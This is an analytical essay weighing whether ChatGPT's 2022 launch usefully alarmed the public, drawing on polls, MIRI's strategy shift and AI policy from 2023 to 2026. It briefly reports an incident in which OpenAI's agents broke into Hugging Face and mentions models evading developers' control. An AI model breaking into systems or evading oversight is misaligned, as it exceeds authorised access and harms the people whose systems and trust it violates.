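In MIRI's January 2024 statement, its new chief executive wrote that developments like the release of ChatGPT seemed to have shifted the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. The chief executive added that policymakers were discussing extinction, and discussing it better than before. MIRI called this "a glimmer of hope", because governments now seemed more likely to stop companies from building an unaligned superintelligence.

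MIRI's evidence was a series of events, none of which it would have predicted at the start of 2023. Yudkowsky's March article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, warned the public, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom.

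GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also made some MIRI staff more pessimistic. The models were more impressive than they had expected, which suggested that companies might reach lethal AGI with few or no new ideas. MIRI still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", though less unlikely than its other plans. It never said the launch was good overall.

Part of the hope also came from what MIRI learned about the public. If ordinary people respond sensibly when they hear about the risk, they presumably would have done so without ChatGPT too, and the launch only revealed this. The launch itself deserves credit only if it changed what people came to believe or when they came to believe it.

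MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, or at least an "off switch" that governments could use later. The public attention that ChatGPT drew gave MIRI something else to try, but it does not explain why MIRI gave up on research. MIRI dates the start of that retreat to late 2020, when Soares wrote that the research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. ChatGPT was released two years later.

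Some people disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, wanted it to keep its focus on research that could support safety standards and persuade the labs. A commenter argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever made an original attempt at alignment, far too few to declare the problem hopeless. Another feared that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment seemed to make progress, whether or not the progress was real. Alignment has since appeared to make progress, with each new generation of Claude scoring better on Anthropic's audits. MIRI has answered that the methods won't work on a superintelligence.

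Yudkowsky and Soares made that case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller published in September 2025. A large publisher probably would not have taken on a book with that title and thesis in 2021. By November 2026, even some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought the companies should stop training new frontier models.

### Would something else have alarmed people?

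A commenter on Critch's post passed on the main objection to crediting the launch, which came from a private chat. If the race between companies had been slower without these releases, some later product would still have frightened the public, possibly at the same level of capability and with as much time left before AGI. On this view, the launch deserves full blame for the speed-up but no credit for the warning, because the public would have had an equally good one anyway.

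Critics who say a later product would have alarmed the public anyway are right to consider what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they have to apply the same test to the race among AI companies. Investors and rivals noticed ChatGPT at the same time as the public, and for the same reason, so a later product that caused the alarm would have caused a race as well. The evidence suggests that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have been racing by the middle of 2023 in any case.

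The public gained time only if the launch brought the alarm forward by more than it brought AGI forward. Without the launch, GPT-4 would probably have caused the alarm fifteen weeks later. The public therefore gained six weeks if AGI came nine weeks sooner, and nothing if it came fifteen weeks sooner, which is the critic's case.

One reply is that slower releases might have caused much less alarm, or none. The participant who passed on the objection thought people were frightened because they saw ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 in quick succession. With more time between releases, people might have got used to each one and never noticed how far AI had come.

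This reply is hard to reconcile with iterative deployment, which is meant to spare people the kind of shock that the alarm depends on. If ChatGPT introduced people to AI smoothly, it must have alarmed them less.

The argument that ChatGPT usefully warned the public also depends on what would probably have happened without it. The argument is strong if Google would have quietly added better language features to its search engine for years. But it fails if OpenAI would have launched its assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, as its officials had considered, because people would then have seen a bigger leap all at once.

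When another commenter complained that the hype mostly drew funding to capabilities, the enthusiast asked how the public could have become concerned without it, since the hype was a big part of what worried people. In the enthusiast's view, both would come eventually, and it was better for them to come early, while there was more time to restrain AI. That is reasonable if restraint follows, though the enthusiast also concedes that the launch made both happen sooner.

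### Opinion before and after the launch

Polls can test some of this, though Our World in Data warns in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. The best series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The age groups in the table come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

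| Survey dates | More excited | More concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

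Pew's second survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release and found almost the same level of concern as a year earlier, though the 2021 question was worded slightly differently. So the launch did not alarm people immediately, which is unsurprising because most Americans had yet to try ChatGPT. Concern then rose by 14 percentage points in less than eight months, a period that also included Sydney, GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Pew's data can't separate the effects of these events. They are equally consistent with the view that ChatGPT set off the whole sequence and the view that GPT-4 would have had the same effect in the spring without ChatGPT.

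Overall concern has hardly changed since the summer of 2023, although AI has improved greatly. This lends some support to the frog theory, because a burst of visible change raised concern sharply and three years of steadier progress did not. But the trends differ by age, with concern since 2023 rising by 13 points among adults under 30 and falling by 12 among people aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Some of the first alarm therefore wore off within two years and returned without another launch like ChatGPT's. If later events can alarm people again, they could probably have caused that alarm the first time without ChatGPT.

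### Extinction or everyday worries

None of these questions is about extinction, but British data on that subject cover the years before the launch and the year after it. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports on a survey in which people picked up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI. By February 2022 the share was 7%, so six years of rapid progress, including GPT-3, had made almost no difference to the public's answers. In 2023 it was 17%, and AI was the only cause to have gained since the previous survey.

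The jump is large, but YouGov ran the 2023 survey around the time of the extinction statement, when the subject was in the headlines. AI was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Britons were also no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, so they seem to have only added AI to a list of possible causes. But 64% thought the government should make realistic contingency plans for threats from AI, up from 44% a year earlier.

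In the United States, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov (2025) found a rise from 37% in March to 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) put the figure at 45%. The samples vary a little, but worry about extinction was about as common as it had been three weeks after GPT-4's release, despite three years of much stronger AI and much louder warnings.

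People worry more about other dangers from AI than about extinction. In the 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about deepfakes, 54% about loss of privacy and 45% about lost jobs. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. The 57% who were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions had a worry close to MIRI's, though many of them may have been thinking of cases such as automated loan refusals.

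Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September after warnings about rogue AI agents, found a higher share of Americans, 73%, concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. The wording probably accounts for some of the gap, since "could potentially threaten" is much weaker than "will cause the end of". Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

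People who worry about extinction also give it little weight in politics. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% of whom thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, so most of those who expected extinction cared more about at least two other things. A person who really believed it would hardly rank it below the cost of living, so many of these answers must be guesses about an unfamiliar subject. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to change this.

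Political differences have also grown. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious. This divide is a problem for MIRI's plan because the United States needs two thirds of its Senate to ratify a formal treaty.

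There is still wide support for slowing down. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But given four options for the pace of development, only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, so MIRI is asking for much more than most of the public wants.

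### What a pessimist would need to believe

For someone with MIRI's views, the alarm helps only if it leads governments to halt frontier development in time. The overall chance of survival depends on how likely such a halt is and on the chances of survival with and without one. The launch may have made a halt more likely by alarming people, but it lowered the chance of survival without one by leaving less time for research.

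The table shows how high *p* has to rise for the launch to break even, if *p* would have been 5% without it. All the numbers are invented.

| View | Survival with a halt (*s*) | Survival without a halt (*f*) | Break-even chance of a halt (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, launch did slight damage | 50% | Falls from 1% to 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Pessimist, launch ruined all research | 50% | Falls from 1% to 0 | 6.9% |
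| Optimist about alignment | 95% | Falls from 90% to 89% | 21% |

The people most pessimistic about alignment research can most easily conclude that the warning outweighed the speed-up. Someone who expects the research to fail loses almost nothing from having less time for it, so even a small improvement in the chance of a halt to AI development makes up for the loss. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to this position. According to MIRI, both think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. An optimist would lose much more from the shorter research period and gain little from a halt.

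Even the pessimist's low threshold is hard to reach if the launch only made the public alarmed sooner. Suppose the 5% chance of a halt is spread evenly over six years. Six more weeks of public alarm then add about 0.1 percentage points, half of what the first row requires. The launch would break even only if losing nine weeks of research reduced the pessimist's remaining hope by about a twentieth instead of a tenth.

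A pessimist who calls the launch clearly good therefore has to believe that it made public alarm stronger for years, and that GPT-4 would not have done the same. The alarm must also last, reach both parties and turn into support for a halt, though most people who expect extinction don't yet vote on the issue. And the launch must not have strengthened opposition to a halt by as much. The companies that would have to stop are far richer than they were in 2022, and more than a billion people now use their products. The polls are some evidence that a sudden shock alarmed the public when six years of quiet progress had not, but very little evidence that only ChatGPT could have been that shock.

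## Did the alarm produce rules and institutions that reduce risk?

The alarm of 2023 led to new rules and public bodies, but most of them had causes besides ChatGPT, and very few allow anyone to stop a dangerous model. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the new rules and bodies were worth the race that came with them.

### A window and a race

Policy researchers use the term *window* for a brief period when events make a change in the law possible. According to Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, organisations worried about frontier AI saw ChatGPT's release as the start of one and worked hard to use it. Leicht, a policy specialist at a think tank, found the results disappointing two years later. He thought advocates had attempted more than the window allowed, and he doubted that their efforts had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more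 likely. He counted public attention as a gain, but thought it should have come anyway, because AI would probably do some medium-sized damage before it did anything catastrophic.

He also suspected that advocates had moved too early. In 2023 the most dangerous abilities had yet to appear, so advocates had to base their case for restrictions on forecasts. Such rules impose paperwork and reporting duties immediately, but nobody notices any disaster they prevent. Some officials who spoke with advocates came to expect AI-designed pathogens very soon. When early tests suggested that current models gave little help in making them, the advocates who had warned those officials lost credibility.

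Leicht gives a reason to doubt that an earlier alarm is better, an assumption behind most defences of the launch. He accepts that his argument is weaker if AI could become dangerous in one jump, without smaller accidents first.

In *ChatGPT*, an early assessment from the Oxford Internet Institute, Gillis, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) warned that the launch had shown companies how much money and publicity such announcements could bring, which might speed up progress further. They wanted governments to get better at spotting new systems before their release.

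Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the resulting competition a race to the bottom and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how people would use and misuse them. She wanted regulators to start by enforcing existing laws, and competition authorities to look harder at the few companies that could afford to build such systems. If she is right that existing laws could address much of the problem, governments already had the power to act before ChatGPT, though they may have needed a shock like it to use that power.

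The most detailed criticism came in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Helen Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper is about *costly signals*, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through.

OpenAI had tried to send a signal of this kind with GPT-4 by publishing a long document on the risks it found in testing. Toner and her co-authors thought ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI published no comparable safety testing for the chatbot, presumably because its customers already used GPT-3.5 widely. The chatbot's success led rivals to try to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" for faster releases. The paper compared this to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It praised Anthropic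 for holding Claude back until another company had released something similar, because Anthropic gave up potential revenue for as long as the delay lasted.

The criticism of the launch is convincing because a careful company would not want to provoke the kind of shortcuts Google took. The praise for Anthropic is less convincing now that the company has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

### How much of it goes back to ChatGPT

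Almost every major measure came after GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT, which makes it hard to say which release caused it.

| Measure | Connection to ChatGPT's launch | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Partial: came eight days after GPT-4 and used GPT-4 as its limit | No frontier lab accepted the pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Partial: followed six months of public competition | The signatories' companies are still building stronger models |
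| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Fairly strong, but shared with GPT-4 | Later summits turned to economic growth |
| British and American safety institutes, November 2023 | The same | Both survive under new names |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | Partial: work began before the launch | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Indirect | The governor vetoed it |
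| California's SB 53, 2025 | Indirect | In force since January 2026 |

The pause letter is the easiest to imagine without ChatGPT, because its organisers could have written much the same text about GPT-4. But part of what alarmed people was the race among the labs, which ChatGPT had set off. The organisers complained that this race had been out of control in recent months. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring so that he could speak freely and later signed the extinction statement, told The New York Times that Google had looked after the technology responsibly until the previous year and was now rushing to match Microsoft.

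In March 2023 the British government promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI with no new regulator. Eight months later it hosted the Bletchley summit on the most extreme risks, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed a joint declaration. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, and traces that crisis to the public release of generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. This is good evidence about the releases as a group, but it can't show that Britain would have stayed calm if GPT-4, rather than ChatGPT, had been the first shock.

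The safety institutes came out of the same period, and Leicht considers them its main success. They test models and hire experts, which doesn't directly threaten anyone's business, so companies had little reason to fight them. They also build expertise and credibility that governments can use later, when the risks are more concrete.

The EU's rules had the longest history before ChatGPT. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act built around a list of high-risk uses. Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* reports that computer scientist Stuart Russell sent the Commission 20 pages of comments on a draft, because the list left out most AI and systems outside it would not count. ChatGPT arrived nineteen months after the proposal. The Council, which represents the member governments, had just agreed to regulate general-purpose models, but Dragoș Tudorache,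 a leading member of the European Parliament, said the chatbot still exposed a "blind spot" in European policy.

Rules of some kind were therefore coming without ChatGPT, but this is one case where its fifteen-week lead over GPT-4 might have mattered. The Parliament approved its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, 28 weeks after ChatGPT's launch and 13 weeks after GPT-4's. If legislators had first seen a good chatbot in mid-March, they would have had less than half as long to write rules for it before that vote. They could still have caught up in the negotiations with member governments, which ran until December.

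### From safety to growth

By the end of 2024, the mood in Congress had changed from urgency to a hands-off approach, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). Chuck Schumer, who had run the Senate's forums on AI, said he and the Speaker of the House had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but Senate Republicans walked away after the November elections. Axios reported that this wasted more than a year of work.

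President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the requirement that the largest developers report their safety tests to the government. At the Paris summit the next month, which the French had renamed the AI Action Summit, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Lawfare points out that the G7's leaders set up a process to study AI's risks shortly after ChatGPT came out, but that their 2025 statement from Alberta was about prosperity and adoption and mostly ignored the possibility of AI malfunctioning or doing harm.

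California had already had its own reversal in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written to Newsom that they feared the bill would harm the state's "innovation economy". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that the fight encouraged people to see regulation and innovation as opposites. Leicht thought the fight's main legacy was an organised opposition whose members knew one another and knew which arguments worked.

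That was too pessimistic. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator. The vetoed bill seems to have helped prepare the way for SB 53, which is an argument for having used the political opening early.

Europe's retreat was smaller than it looked. The EU Council gave final approval to a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, EUbusiness reported in June in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package moved the deadline for most high-risk uses to December 2027 but left the start of enforcement for general-purpose models at 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act*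 (2025). Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said Brussels had mostly bought itself time.

The EU delayed the part of its AI Act that matters less to someone worried about existential risk. The postponed rules cover uses such as screening job applicants and were in the original 2021 proposal. The EU kept the date for its rules on powerful models, and those are the rules ChatGPT did most to shape.

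### Did the boom help opponents more?

Some critics argue that ChatGPT strengthened opponents of regulation at least as much as supporters. Regulation usually spreads its benefits thinly across the public while a few companies bear the costs, which gives those companies a strong reason to fight it. After 2022, AI companies had far more to lose and more money to spend on opposing regulation.

OpenAI's conduct in Brussels is the usual example. Altman spent the spring of 2023 calling for regulation and told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful systems. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, then published documents showing what the company had said in private. Three OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022. That September, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, a label that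 would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. The company asked legislators to drop an amendment covering AI text that people might mistake for a human's, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

OpenAI got much of this. The Parliament's version left out the amendment and the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It imposed fewer duties on "foundation models", a separate category that OpenAI supported. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, summarised OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate".

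However, the dates weaken the case against the launch. OpenAI held the meeting and wrote the paper before ChatGPT existed, when few people outside the industry had heard of the company. Google and Microsoft were then lobbying for much the same thing, and would have kept lobbying without ChatGPT. The launch probably improved OpenAI's bargaining position. In May 2023 Altman suggested that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe. That threat would have worried nobody a year earlier, though he soon withdrew it.

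OpenAI's argument had some merit. Developers had used GPT-3 for two years without a major safety incident, and it makes some sense to write separate rules for very capable models instead of calling every general-purpose system high risk. But the launch didn't clearly make the Act stricter, since the drafts from before ChatGPT were tougher in one respect.

Campaign money is better evidence that the boom changed politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards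 and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei himself gave it $1 million.

Money from the AI boom therefore funded both sides. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained very little from his defeat. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election, which observers took as a sign that the networks knew how unpopular AI had become. In November 2026 voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the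 closest races lost too, so the results are better evidence of the limits of AI money than of support for any particular law.

Lobbying over the text of bills is less visible and may matter more. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Bores said OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. The same day, OpenAI's head of global affairs listed independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures the company had supported. Both statements could be accurate if OpenAI changed its position.

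The alarm also helped opponents by strengthening the case for racing China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how key officials in the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Officials concluded that the United States had to beat China, though the same beliefs could also have supported slowing down. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the same reasoning to reject a pause, saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". The rivalry predates ChatGPT, since American controls on chip exports to China date from October 2022, but the alarm made winning seem more important.

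Opponents would probably have gained most of these advantages from GPT-4 a few months later. Anyone who discounts the launch's contribution to the safety institutes for that reason also has to discount its contribution to Leading the Future.

### The second window

Political interest in frontier AI returned in 2026, but the reasons politicians gave had little to do with ChatGPT. According to Hogan Lovells' *The narrowing window for AI policy*, the Trump administration issued an executive order in June that introduced a voluntary review of frontier models before release, which some lawyers have compared to the approval of new medicines. In July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu justified it partly by citing the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. In September Senator Ruben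 Gallego called for a Senate committee on AI. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* gives his reasons as a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over the race to build self-improving AI, and what one of the company's top scientists said in response.

OpenAI also changed its public position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. He attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities.

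All this supports Leicht's point that later events would have drawn attention anyway. It also supports his view of timing, since advocates in 2026 can point to a real break-in, while in 2023 they had only forecasts. The drawback of waiting is that the models are now much stronger, and Lehane himself describes the window as closing. Advocates had also kept some influence from the first round. When Congress tried in 2025 to forbid states from regulating AI, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. Amba Kak, in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, credited a much broader coalition than before, though she thought its members would find it harder to agree on what they wanted.

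A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it went further on safety by including a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, forecasts deadlock until the midterm elections and a better chance of compromise afterwards.

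### Laws on the books and safer models

It is harder to tell whether the existing measures have made anyone safer, because most are so new. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. These duties make it harder for a company to quietly abandon its own promises. But the company still writes the framework, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but does not apply until 2027.

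The EU can do much more. It can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue, and it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Of all the rules that followed ChatGPT, these come closest to letting a government slow AI development. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how willing it is to use them against an American company. They also apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, while lab employees worry most about models that only the labs can use.

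The Hugging Face break-in was a fair test of the American system. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development afterwards, but the company made that decision itself. The following month, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's Lehane conceded that frontier labs still "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", which is about right for the United States.

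The institutes have probably reduced risk a little by giving governments staff who can test a model and understand the results. If a later law lets officials block a release, someone will have to judge which models are unsafe, and that is much easier with staff who have done this work since 2023. On this view, governments gained expertise in the first policy window that they may use in the second, and perhaps a few months of that expertise is due to ChatGPT.

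The gains are also easy to lose. The Senate draft would let the federal government block models, a stronger power than any state has, but it would also override the state laws that advocates have already won. If negotiators weaken the blocking power and keep the override, the United States could end up with less protection than it had before the second window opened.

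## Did talk of extinction crowd out attention to present harms?

Many researchers who had spent years documenting the damage AI already does argued that the alarm ChatGPT set off in 2023 was pulling attention, money and legislation toward speculative disasters and away from discrimination, labour conditions, fraud and the power of a few companies. If they were right, the public alarm that Critch counts in OpenAI's favour also did harm. The evidence on public opinion and news coverage mostly goes against their claim. There is little evidence on budgets, and government documents seem to have given far more space to security than to extinction.

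### What the critics said

The open letter calling for a pause cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-made media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust chatbots too much and moves responsibility from the companies to the machines. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign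 citing their research*.

Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in May 2023 drew the same response. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked people to "recognise when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply by the philosopher Huw Price, quotes the editorial's harshest passage, which says the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

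*AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in Scientific American, makes the fullest case that talk of extinction crowded out attention to present harms. Hanna and Bender pointed to routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and to management software that helps employers underpay workers. They argued that company research on existential risk was leading regulators to focus on imaginary scenarios.

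The claim that extinction talk serves the industry is the weaker part of the charge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why fear and investment grew together. ChatGPT made people more interested in generative AI and more willing to invest in it, and the faster development that followed made more of them worry about existential risk. Microsoft was preparing its $10 billion investment in OpenAI long before the alarm, which fits this explanation. The alarm also did not make regulation easy to avoid, as the industry's hard fight against California's SB 1047 showed. The critics' best example is the contrast between Altman's public calls for regulation and OpenAI's private lobbying in Brussels, but that lobbying began before ChatGPT came out.

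### Would the same laws address both?

The usual reply is that the two kinds of harm have common causes. Brauner and Chan, two researchers who helped draft the 2023 statement on extinction, made this case in the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. One of their examples is a health system that meant to give care to the patients who needed it most. Its algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. The designers didn't know how to get the behaviour they intended, which is the alignment problem on a small scale.

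Their other common cause is pressure to deploy AI quickly with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles for the sake of efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot under commercial pressure. Brauner and Chan proposed four measures for both problems:

- public oversight of the computing power and data that companies use
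- independent audits of AI labs
- human control over critical decisions
- more spending on safety and on AI's social effects

Audits are the most convincing of the four. They have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they might one day catch a model that is evading its developers' control. But other measures address only one set of concerns, so a legislature with time for one bill still has to choose. Capping the size of training runs doesn't help someone the police arrest because of a faulty face match, and paying artists for their work doesn't make a superintelligence safer.

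Price argues that people can't dismiss extinction merely because they find it unlikely. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offers commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. The principle is sound, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget. That depends on how likely extinction is, and the two camps disagree widely about this. Someone who puts the chance near zero will regard any time spent on it as wasted, while Critch, who puts it around 80%, will regard most other AI policy as a side issue.

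People worried about catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that everyday problems get all the attention. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) objects that the EU's AI Act doesn't directly address human extinction, and that American state laws mostly deal with privacy, deepfakes, transparency and discrimination. Its description of the state laws was fair at the time, before California passed SB 53.

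### Three experiments on distraction

Both complaints depend on the idea that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

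Participants in each experiment saw five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

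The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
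| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Nearly all the ratings of immediate harm rose, though only one rise was statistically significant. If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen. In the third experiment, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

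The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. That result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the third experiment did not replicate it. The two estimates are about equally precise, judging by the reported unadjusted *p*-values. Their average is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small and could well be chance. Still, the experiments did find some sign of distraction.

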